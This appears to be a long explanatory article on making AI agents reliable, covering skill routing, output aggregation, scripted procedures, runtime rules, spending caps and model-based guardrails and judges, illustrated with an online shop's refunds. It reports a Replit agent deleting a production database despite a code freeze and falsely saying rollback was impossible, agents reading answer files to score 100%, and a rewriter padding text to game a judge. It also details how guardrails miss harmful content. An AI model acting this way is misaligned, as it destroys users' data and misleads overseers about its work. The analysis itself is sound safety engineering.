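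The proof applies to teams whose agents take turns reading the same growing record. Separate roles may help developers organise that work, but they give the model nothing it couldn't have had in one conversation. Kim and colleagues' agents worked from separate contexts, so the proof doesn't apply to them and is consistent with their large gains on financial research.

### Choosing among many skills

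When one agent replaces a team of specialised agents, each specialist's role becomes a skill in the single agent's list. Li uses "skill" to mean a description of a job together with instructions for doing it, and the agent chooses a skill by its description. Replacing a team of four produces a list of four skills, which is easy to manage, but a large company might need hundreds.

Li tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose from long lists, using 200 invented skills in areas such as mathematics, coding and translation. Each task had one correct skill. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time from lists of up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from a list of 200. This curve fits the results closely:

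accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a short list, and κ is the length at which accuracy falls to half of α. For GPT-4o mini, κ is about 92 and γ about 1.7. The curve then gives an accuracy of roughly 90% for 20 skills, 70% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. Li describes this as a phase transition, but accuracy falls steadily across these values, so a developer who watches for a sudden drop could lose a good deal of accuracy before noticing.

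Similarity between skills seems to matter more than the number of skills. When all 20 skills were clearly different, both models chose correctly every time. Li then added skills with similar descriptions, such as computing an average alongside calculating a sum. Accuracy fell by 7% to 30% when each original skill had one similar alternative, and by 17% to 63% when it had two. Longer instructions within each skill made no clear difference.

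In hierarchical routing, the model first picks a group of related skills and then a skill within that group. With 60 to 120 skills in groups of three, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. For the shop, the model might first choose between payments, deliveries and product advice, and then, if it chose payments, between a refund, a store credit and a cancelled charge.

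The routing test probably exaggerates the harm from a wrong choice. The skills within a group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and Li counted only one of them as correct. Any of the three would have satisfied a user who wanted a total, whereas a refund and a store credit have quite different consequences. Li tested only two models, both now old, so the thresholds of 20 or 90 skills aren't a reliable guide for current models.

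The remedy doesn't depend on these exact numbers, and a single agent can apply it. The agent can make both choices itself, or ordinary code can offer it only the tools for the current stage. Shorter tool lists and clearer descriptions may provide much of what developers hope to get from specialised agents.

### What several copies of one model can add

Another approach is to give copies of one model different instructions and combine their outputs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) examines when this can produce an output that no single prompt could. The paper represents an output as a list of quantities, such as how much of a reading list covers each topic. In this model, the designer's prompt can reward only broad features of the output, and each copy produces whatever earns the most reward within its abilities.

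They identify three ways to gain from combining outputs. The first is that the combination can give a result the model can't produce alone. Suppose the model can't list sound references without inventing some. One copy of the model, given one prompt, outputs (1, 0, 1), and another copy, given a different prompt, outputs (0, 1, 1), where the first two numbers count different kinds of invented reference and the third counts sound ones. Keeping only what the two lists share gives (0, 0, 1), with nothing invented. This works only because the copies invented different references.

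Combining specialised agents can also add breadth. Suppose a designer wants a list of papers split equally between machine learning and economics. That list would score 0.5 on each subject, but a list filled with papers on a third topic would score 0.6 on each. A model told to cover both subjects will therefore choose the third topic. The designer can instead ask one copy of the model for machine learning papers and another for economics papers, then join the lists.

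In the remaining case, the model could produce the desired output, but no prompt would make it do so. For example, it may be able to produce a list of references that are all sound, but every available prompt also rewards some unwanted material. Each copy of the model then includes as much of that material as its limits allow. If two copies add different unwanted material, keeping only what both include removes it.

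Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining outputs is useless, as they define it, unless it does at least one of these three things. Only the first guarantees a benefit by itself, and the other two must meet stricter conditions. They also construct examples of all three with real models, including GPT-5.4, in a small reference-listing task.

In this theory, selecting one of the copies' outputs therefore never helps, because a single prompt could already have produced it. The theory assumes that each copy always gives the best output for its instructions, so it leaves out the random mistakes that make it useful to sample many answers and keep the best. It can explain why a team covers a wider range, as in the financial research, but it can't show whether the team's failures are less erratic.

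### Teams of different models

The strongest argument for a team is that its members might have different abilities. One model can't reproduce another by role-playing, so the single-conversation proof doesn't apply to a team of different models. Experiments so far give this argument little support.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* includes a pilot test in which AFlow could use both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in one workflow. On DROP, the mixed workflow scored 85.5, above any workflow using only GPT-4o mini but below the best Haiku-only workflow, which scored 87.5. Across the six benchmarks, mixed workflows beat the best single-model workflow by at most 0.4 points and trailed it by as much as 5.1. The researchers note that AFlow hadn't fully optimised the mixed workflows and still expect well-designed ones to be useful.

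Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. The seven centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while the six decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. The best decentralised team combined two copies of GPT-5 with one of the much smaller GPT-5 nano and scored 56%, compared with 50% for a team of only GPT-5 in the same arrangement. The difference is six tasks out of 100, which could easily disappear in another run.

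The paper also highlights a team in which a weaker Claude model directed stronger ones. This team scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of only the stronger model. Elsewhere, the paper gives the comparison figure for the stronger model as 43%, which would turn the gain into a small loss. More consistently, teams did better with the stronger model in the working roles than as the orchestrator, although the differences were only 2 to 5 points.

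These teams mixed stronger and weaker general models, and none included a model trained for a speciality. They are a poor test of the idea that a specialist in tax law and a specialist in accounting could together outperform a generalist. The earlier example of Medprompt, in which a general model outperformed models trained for medicine, counts somewhat against that idea. The strongest models in these teams were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and general models have become much stronger since.

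Cost is a stronger argument for using different models. A shop can send simple questions to a small model and difficult complaints to a large one. Gravara and colleagues measured substantial savings from compound systems, with a small loss of accuracy. For some jobs, such as the shop's date check, the cheapest specialised component is ordinary code.

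## Fixed procedures and enforced rules

Code is predictable, but each piece of it guarantees something quite narrow, and it is easy to assume that it guarantees more.

Suppose a customer called Maria Lopez writes to the online shop about a broken kettle but leaves out her order number. The lookup returns orders from two customers with that name. Both bought the $60 kettle this month, and the agent picks the wrong order.

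### What each safeguard guarantees

A fixed workflow guarantees the order of the steps, so it checks the delivery date before every payment. It would still look up the wrong Maria Lopez's delivery date, find that it was recent, and pay her.

Developers can enforce a schema while the model generates its output. At each position, the software gives zero probability to every token that would break the format, and the decoder draws from the rest. Unless the output hits a length limit, the harness always receives a tool call with an order number and an amount in the right places. The schema guarantees only the form of the call, so a $60 refund for order A178 fits it whether or not A178 belongs to the woman who complained.

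Argument checks compare the values in a tool call with the shop's records. The shop's checks on price and delivery date would both pass, because the other kettle cost the same and also arrived recently. A check that the signed-in account placed the order would catch the mistake every time, if customers have to sign in and somebody thought to write the check.

Permissions, such as the payment account's $100 cap, determine what a component can do. The shop could also use an account that only returns money to the card that paid for the order. No refund could then go to a stranger's card, but the other Maria Lopez did pay for order A178, so her refund would still go through.

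A spending limit applies to a total over time. With only a cap of $100 per refund, an agent that wrongly issued 500 refunds of $60 would cost the shop $30,000. A daily limit of $2,000 guarantees that the day's refunds stay within that amount, whatever goes wrong. It also blocks the 34th $60 refund of the day, even if the customer deserves it.

An approval step guarantees that a person agreed before the money moved, but not that they had the right information. If the screen shows only "Maria Lopez, kettle, $60", even a careful member of staff could approve the wrong refund.

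Making actions reversible lets people undo mistakes. For example, the shop could hold each refund for a day before sending it to the bank, so that staff can cancel it. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake within the day, and all honest customers wait a day longer for their money.

### Turning instructions into scripts

Salesforce, a business software company that sells AI agents under the name Agentforce, has moved from written instructions towards fixed steps. In October 2025, it introduced Agent Script, a language that lets developers specify parts of an agent's behaviour in code (Salesforce, 2025).

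Salesforce's architects explain that in the earlier version, the longer a procedure was, the more likely the agent was to lose necessary context before finishing it. That version also kept no record of which mandatory steps a customer had completed, so the agent could return to a completed step. The newer version, generally available since February 2026, runs fixed steps separately from the model's reasoning.

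According to Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, the script turns words such as "always", "before" and "never" into executable logic. For the shop, "always check the delivery date before refunding" would become a step that code runs rather than a sentence in the model's input. Developers don't have to script everything. Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, describes six levels of control, from letting the model choose its actions without instructions to scripting them.

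A Salesforce representative told the trade site Salesforce Ben that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. That is a reasonable standard, but the company has a product to sell. Salesforce claims on its *Agent Script* page that the product "eliminates random deviations", but a script can do this only in the steps it prescribes. If the model still classifies messages as describing damage or not, its classifications can vary.

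The account of lost and repeated steps is more credible, because companies rarely publicise faults in their own products. But Salesforce was describing them in the old version while promoting its replacement. Its experience is a good reason to put mandatory steps in code, but we can't tell from it how many failures this prevents.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how reliable a small model can become inside a fixed procedure. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves with D disks, or 1,048,575 with 20.

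MAKER gives GPT-4.1 mini each move as a separate task. The prompt contains the rules, the procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position, which the software puts into the prompt for the next step. The model never receives the full history, so old text can't interfere with its output.

For each move, the software samples several answers and accepts the first one that gets k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong samples agree on a single alternative. The right answer then wins with probability

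P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, about one move in a billion goes wrong, and the whole million-move task succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of making all million moves correctly with the same p is practically zero. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost of a longer task rises only slightly faster than its length. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

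The software also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues found that when a program repaired formatting errors instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps. A malformed answer was often a sign of confused reasoning, so forcing every answer into a schema could hide a useful warning.

Correctly formatted answers could still be wrong. One step took 18 votes because two wrong answers kept getting votes alongside the right one. Both were correctly formatted, but they put disk 13 on a peg where the rules didn't allow it.

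The experiment depended on a known procedure with two rules. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Each step has exactly one right answer, so the software can count votes by matching answers exactly. Everything the model needs also fits in a short prompt. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether a model can execute a plan, and left the insight needed to find one for later work. They also acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle without a language model. The result is evidence about how to make many model calls reliable, but a company with a procedure this exact would do better to write a program.

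If a plan is wrong, carrying it out correctly doesn't fix the error. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a system that had to find an earl's paternal grandmother. A small planning model set up a search for the earl's mother instead of his father. The search agent carried out that search correctly, but it was for the wrong person.

Voting can also fail when the procedure is known. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They put the best strategy in every prompt and asked for one move at a time. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, this approach stopped working beyond n = 11, which takes only 143 moves. Voting helped, but it couldn't correct a few hard steps that the model got wrong more than half the time.

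The formula explains why. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10. More votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini as far as n = 13 by having it predict several moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed. The steps that were hard also differed between models, which is a better argument for mixing models than the mixed teams' benchmark scores.

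In business procedures, an early mistake can also undermine the steps that follow. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that a wrong classification at the start of a tax calculation can distort the jurisdiction, the rate and the exemptions. At the shop, a model might classify the broken kettle as an unwanted one. Even if every later step followed the procedure for unwanted goods perfectly, the customer would still get the wrong outcome.

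### How a runtime rule works

When an agent chooses its own steps, developers can attach rules to its actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. In its example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to their son, Bob. A rule makes the agent ask for confirmation if the recipient isn't a verified family member, in case it has found a different Bob.

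The shop's approval rule would look like this in the same language:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check amount_over_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a call to `issue_refund`. AgentSpec intercepts the call before the refund happens and runs the condition, a function that returns true or false. If a rule has several conditions, all of them must be true before the enforcement takes effect. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask a person, run a predefined action, or ask a language model to reconsider, in which case the result again depends on a model's judgement. Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' runs took 10 to 25 seconds.

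Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent controlling a simulated household robot. Across ten categories of hazardous tasks, the agent completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category without the rules and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%.

In another test, a coding agent given risky instructions tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 (79%). Wang and colleagues report over 90%, which matches their data if we leave out two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the risky fault. Human reviewers found 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

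These tests show that rules can stop dangers somebody has already described, but not how often rules would catch erratic failures, such as an agent mishandling a sensible request. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, and the instructions explicitly called for the risky behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the code and household agents, they gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples. In the remaining cases, its rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code and 95.56% of the household hazards. Some rules protected only the system files named in the examples and missed similar ones. Another rule banned pouring liquids, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

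### Estimating the risk before a rule is broken

AgentSpec acts when an agent is about to do something that a rule covers. ProbGuard, previously called Pro2Guard, tries to act earlier by estimating where the agent's behaviour is likely to lead. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Nothing unsafe has happened yet, but the risk grows while the robot is away.

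An expert first defines the unsafe state, such as the stove being on while the robot has been out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes. The software reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination is a state. The software then builds a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It estimates these probabilities from recorded runs:

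P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of times a run moved from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of moves out of state i, and k_i is the number of states that could follow i. Adding 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the recorded runs.

The probability h(i) of ever reaching the unsafe state from state i then follows from

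h(i) = Σ_j P(j | i) h(j)

where h is 1 for the unsafe state and 0 for any state that can't lead to it. If the probability of staying safe, 1 − h(i), falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

Suppose the shop's agent has sent a $60 refund and received no confirmation. In past runs, the agent then checked the payment's status 70% of the time, which resolved the problem. It waited 20% of the time and sent the refund again 10% of the time, giving the customer $120. Waiting returns the agent to the same choice, so the risk h of a double refund is given by h = 0.1 + 0.2h, or h = 0.125. The probability of staying safe is therefore 87.5%, and a monitor with a 90% threshold would intervene. An idempotency key would be better here, because it makes a second request harmless without requiring a probability estimate.

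Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a household agent that used GPT-4o mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
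| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest stopping rule lowered the unsafe rate by 38 percentage points and the completion rate by 49. An agent can achieve a low unsafe rate by doing almost nothing. The warning offered a better trade-off, lowering the unsafe rate by 27 points and the completion rate by 12. But the warning is only text in the prompt, which the model may not follow, and the unsafe rate was more than five times as high as with stopping at the same threshold.

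Wang, Wei and colleagues also applied the monitor to self-driving software that didn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.7, the monitor gave its longest average warning, 38.66 seconds, but flagged every safe drive.

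Each Markov chain came from only 30 recorded runs. The researchers calculated that estimating the risk for the household agent to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take at least 530 runs. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the chosen facts captured everything relevant about the agent's situation.

### Listing failures and limiting consequences

Rules can work by naming the mistakes an agent might make or by limiting what any mistake can do. Suppose an agent can fail in many ways, where failure i has probability p_i and causes a loss of L_i. If at most one of them happens in a given case, the expected loss is

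E = Σ_i p_i L_i

A rule that reliably prevents one failure removes one term from the sum but leaves the terms for unforeseen failures unchanged. A limit of c on the loss replaces every L_i with the smaller of L_i and c, including in the terms for unforeseen failures.

For example, an agent might misread an unusually formatted price and request a $6,000 refund for a $60 kettle. The shop may have no rule about misread prices, but the payment account would still reject the refund because it exceeds the account's $100 limit. It would also reject the refund if the error came from a faulty database, a new version of the model or an unlucky token sample. The best argument for using deterministic safeguards against unpredictable failures is that they can block a harmful action without anyone having predicted its cause.

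Someone still has to foresee the kind of harm. A cap on refunds does not stop an agent from sending one customer's address to another, so the shop needs a separate limit for each way the agent can affect the world. This is much easier than listing every possible cause of harm, because the shop can go through the agent's tools one by one. It gets harder when one of the tools is a terminal that can run any program.

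A hand-written household rule in AgentSpec let the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants. The rule prevented 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios, and it would also protect any object not on the list, such as a laptop or a toaster. By contrast, the model-written rules that named particular system files left every other file exposed.

A list of permitted actions blocks any legitimate action it omits. If nobody added the dog's bowl, the robot can't fill it. A lower refund cap reduces the largest possible loss but sends more valid refunds to staff. The shop can estimate how many from its records before choosing the cap. If 2% of its valid refunds exceed $100, a $100 cap will send that 2% to staff.

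The more serious objection is that an agent can do harm through actions it is allowed to take. It could issue 33 wrong refunds of $60 every day without reaching the $2,000 limit. It could also refuse a customer whose kettle arrived broken, and because a refusal moves no money, no payment check would run. The shop could require a `deny_refund` tool call before the agent refuses anyone, and have code send the case to staff if the order passes the date and price checks. That would catch many wrong refusals, but the shop would add the rule only if someone had recognised that a refusal can do harm.

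### The Replit database

A 2025 database deletion by Replit's coding agent shows the difference between an instruction and a permission. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should make no further changes, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. The Stack quotes Lemkin asking how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

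The freeze was an instruction in words, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production at the time. An agent with permission to change test data could therefore also change live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had begun automatically separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reports. According to Fortune (2025), Replit was also introducing a planning-only mode, in which users could work with the agent without risking live code. Neither change depends on knowing why the agent deleted the data. If the agent's credentials work only for the development database, the live data will survive even if the agent makes the same mistake again, whatever the reason.

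"Categorically" fairly describes what separate databases can achieve, if the credentials really are separate. The agent could still delete the development data, or write faulty code that the user then publishes, damaging the live data.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune reports that he recovered the deleted data. The application was only a demonstration, though it contained real data, and heise online reports that he lost about 100 hours of work. No database permission could have prevented the false statement about the rollback, because the agent needed no special access to write it. If Lemkin had believed it, he might never have tried to restore the data.

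## Using models to check other models

Replit's agent described the rollback incorrectly in fluent English, and ordinary code rarely catches that kind of mistake. The online shop would have a similar problem if its agent promised a refund but never issued it. In these cases, developers use a model-based guardrail, which is either a classifier or a language-model judge.

### How a classifier and a judge reach a verdict

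A classifier learns from labelled examples. The shop would collect several thousand old messages, have staff mark the ones that describe damage, and train a model to give those a high score. For each new message, the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a line of code compares it with a threshold. The classifier relies on what it learned from the examples, not on a written policy, so if nearly every damaged item in them was a kettle, it may do badly on a message about a cracked mirror.

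A judge is a language model that receives the policy in its prompt. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), the judges' prompts list 16 categories of unsafe content, such as fraud, followed by the conversation. An input guardrail receives only the user's message, while an output guardrail also receives the model's reply. The judge must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. The shop could change a judge's policy by editing a sentence, without collecting new examples.

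Behind a judge's one-word verdict there is also a score. If the judge must answer YES or NO, and we ignore all other tokens, the softmax formula at temperature 1 becomes

P(YES) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_NO − z_YES))

where z_YES and z_NO are the model's scores for the two tokens. Software can compare this probability with a threshold, just as it does with a classifier's output. Some guardrails combine both methods. Meta's Llama Guard models, for example, are language models with further training in classifying content, and they still take a written policy in the prompt.

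The two methods can disagree considerably. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) scored 4,276 model outputs from 0 to 10, once with a set of classifiers and simple rules and once with a judge. The correlation was 0.456, so either score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. They take this to mean that the methods provide complementary information, but it could also mean that at least one of them is often wrong.

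### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a guardrail estimates the probability p that a refund is a mistake. With a lower threshold, it catches more mistakes but also flags more correct refunds. The best setting depends on what each error costs. If a wrong refund costs the shop $60 and a staff review costs $3, a review is worthwhile when

p × $60 > $3

so the shop should flag every refund with p above 5%. This assumes that staff recognise the mistake when they see it, and that about five in a hundred refunds with a score of 5% really are wrong.

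When scores are close together, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many outputs are flagged. On the RAIL Guard scale, where higher is better, 10% of the outputs scored below the threshold of 7. The median was 7.5, so raising the threshold by half a point could have flagged up to half of the outputs.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 2% of them are failures. A guardrail catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions.

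| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Correct actions | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

The guardrail raises 288 alarms, and 98 of them are false. A third of its alarms are therefore wrong, even though it makes few errors on either kind of action. In general, the share of false alarms is

f(1 − b) / (rb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of actions that fail, r is the share of failures the guardrail catches, and f is the share of correct actions it flags.

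If the shop switches to a better model that fails on only 0.2% of actions, the same guardrail will catch 19 of 20 failures and raise about 100 false alarms, so 84% of its alarms will be false. Staff who see that many false alarms may well start approving cases without looking at them.

If the guardrail blocks whatever it flags, it now stops 100 correct actions to stop 19 wrong ones. At these rates, it blocks more correct actions than wrong ones when the agent fails on less than about 1% of its actions. That can still be worthwhile if a wrong action does far more harm than blocking a correct one.

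A 95% catch rate for failures is also optimistic. Verma and colleagues gave four models 400 scenarios involving tools. Without a guardrail, the models made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs. When a guardrail checked each call before it ran, the rate fell to 7.7%, with a false-positive rate of 2.2%. The guardrail prevented only a little over a quarter of the unsafe runs. Such a modest result is fairly believable because the researchers were testing their own product.

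The best place for the check varied between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking the text of the agent's reply left 2.4% of runs unsafe, while checking its tool calls left 6.8%. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking the tool calls worked better.

### Harmless documents changed the verdicts

A guardrail's error rates can also change with the text surrounding what it checks. She et al. tested this on Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and on two general OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as judges. Each guardrail classified 6,795 harmful requests twice, first with the request alone and then with five Wikipedia passages added, which a search program had selected as relevant. The passages didn't make the request any less harmful, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

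Adding the passages changed a guardrail's verdict on 10.9% of requests on average, and on between 3% and 24% depending on the guardrail. On average, 72% of the changes were from a right verdict to a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. For more than a fifth of all the harmful requests, it correctly flagged the request on its own but passed it when the passages were added.

Adding the passages also affected guardrails on outputs, changing an average of 8.4% of their verdicts on replies from eight models, with a range of 5% to 15%. Of the 150 changes that the researchers examined by hand, 64% were from right to wrong. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guardrail on inputs and the least stable on outputs, so a company can't assume that a guardrail will do both jobs equally well.

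The study did not repeat identical runs as a control, so some verdicts might have changed by chance, even at a temperature of zero. Between two identical runs, a change from right to wrong is exactly as likely as the reverse. On inputs, 28% of the changes were from wrong to right, so chance can explain at most those and an equal share in the opposite direction, or 56% altogether. The documents probably account for at least the other 44%.

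A single passage changed many verdicts, and using up to ten made little further difference. Random passages had a slightly smaller effect than relevant ones on most output guardrails. In another experiment, She and colleagues used 1,569 harmless requests from tests for excessive refusal. The passages changed about 14% of the input verdicts, but here only a third of the changes were from right to wrong.

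Both results make sense if harmless passages push verdicts towards "safe". That shift would cause more missed harmful requests and fewer false alarms, much as a higher threshold for flagging would. Unlike a threshold, which a developer sets deliberately, the shift depends on which passages the search program finds.

Two simple remedies helped only a little. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced the rate of changed judgments by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced the rate for all five guardrails on outputs and for three of the five on inputs. However, for four of the five on inputs, a larger share of the remaining changes were from right to wrong.

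Guardrails are also less reliable on long inputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails on texts of 250 to 32,000 tokens. The share of unsafe content they caught fell by more than 50% on average as the texts got longer. Checking the text in chunks was one of two remedies that improved the results, but each extra chunk makes a false alarm more likely. If each chunk has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a text of 20 chunks has an 18% chance of at least one.

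These studies concern harmful content, so they don't measure how often a judge would misread a complaint about a kettle. But the weakness seems likely to affect the shop's judge too, which might give the same complaint a different verdict depending on which policy pages the harness attached. Sending the judge only the message and the relevant rule should reduce this risk. Deliberate attacks lower these guardrails' performance further.

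### When a judge has the last word

Developers also use judges to decide whether a change to an agent is an improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such a system on contract review, compliance and code quality. One model rewrote an agent's instructions, a judge helped score the results, and software kept the version with the best score. Approving a live refund is a different task, but a judge could make many of the same errors in it.

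Some of the judge's scores were too generous. One program repeatedly reserved memory without releasing it, so it would eventually crash under heavy use. A human expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, while the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional style. Another program contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge called its error handling defensive and also gave it 4. The judge had found the relevant code but treated a fault as a strength, so telling it to look more carefully might not have helped.

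The judge also confused minor problems with serious ones. In one contract, an agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal. The judge marked this as a failure because the agent hadn't flagged a stray semicolon. In another case, it rejected a correct explanation because a particular phrase was missing.

Such errors become more harmful when another model is used to raise the score. The model that rewrote the instructions made the agent fill its explanations with words that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

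Some of the worst failures came from the software around the judge. A rewrite once replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software then couldn't interpret the judge's output, so it recorded a default score of 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores were, so the system selected the broken version as the best.

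Wahi tried to improve the code-quality judge by rewriting its scoring guide. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score limits and extra checking steps did not increase exact agreement with the reference scores. The fifth change made the judge write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. The improvement may be real, since a model that outputs the score first can only justify it afterwards, but the evidence is weak. The percentages represent 23 and 28 of 54 code folders, and the original judge had agreed with the reference on 25. Each figure comes from one run, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the folders.

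### Five layers around the judge

Wahi concludes that a judge should advise, while deterministic checks have the final authority. The resulting system has five layers:

- **Sealed test environments** keep agents away from stored answers. In an earlier version, agents found the answer files and scored 100% on a contract test. Without access to them, the same agent scored 68.1%.
- **Separate roles** ensure that no component both proposes a change and applies it. The models that diagnose problems, write changes and judge them have no tools and keep no memory between rounds.
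- **Mechanical checks** limit the size of each change, search for instructions to use forbidden tools and confirm that the output format still works.
- **Hidden test cases** show whether an improvement extends beyond the cases used to make it.
- **Impossible cases** have reference answers that no honest analysis would produce, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

The system applies a change only if the mechanical checks and the judge both approve it, and then keeps it only if the agent's pass rate doesn't fall. The judge can't override a mechanical rejection. In the shop, a refund wouldn't go through if the date check had failed, even if a judge found the customer's story convincing.

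If both checks must approve, the judge can't let through anything the code would have stopped, and this is true regardless of Wahi's data. But the judge can add false alarms, and it can't correct a faulty rule.

Over about fifty rounds, the deterministic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. In six of these cases, the judge had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system detected each drop by rerunning the tests, then undid the change. A shop can't test a live refund this way before the money moves.

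Two of the other rejections arose because the shared instructions allowed three new examples per round, while the mechanical check allowed only one. Developers who enforce a rule in code also need to keep the agent's instructions consistent with it.

Wahi acknowledges several remaining problems. The judge is itself a language model, and it reads text that another model wrote to pass its review. After a rejection, the writing model can revise its text up to three times using the judge's objections, so the final version may be better or may only be more likely to pass that judge. Mechanical checks find only the problems someone has listed. Three kinds of failure have no deterministic fix, including the judge's errors about severity and its rejection of text that lacks particular wording.

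The work comes from one author using one family of models, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. It also includes no comparison with the same system without the layers. The examples are good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how many the five layers prevent.

### Learning from consequences

A guardrail that only blocks a bad action leaves the agent without an alternative. RAIL Guard can have a model rewrite a rejected output using the evaluator's feedback. Verma and colleagues report that 96.9% of 426 rejected outputs then passed, compared with 49.1% when the original model tried again without feedback. But the average usefulness rating fell from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5. The same evaluator also decided which rewrites passed, so some of the gain may come from writing to suit the evaluator, as in Wahi's system.

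Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead train a guardrail on what happens after an action. In one of their examples, an agent with a $50 budget has seven items worth $469.89 in its shopping cart and can remove five before checkout. Llama 3.1 8B first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a guardrail that checked one step at a time might approve all three. But the third removal made it impossible to stay within the budget, because four items remained, only two more could be removed, and the two cheapest cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together.

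Their guardrail estimates whether a safe path still exists after an action. In simplified form, the value of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), max_a′ Q(s′, a′) }

Here s′ is the situation that follows, and a′ is any action available there. In the driving test, the margin ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, so Q is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes action a and then steers as well as possible. The guardrail allows the action if Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

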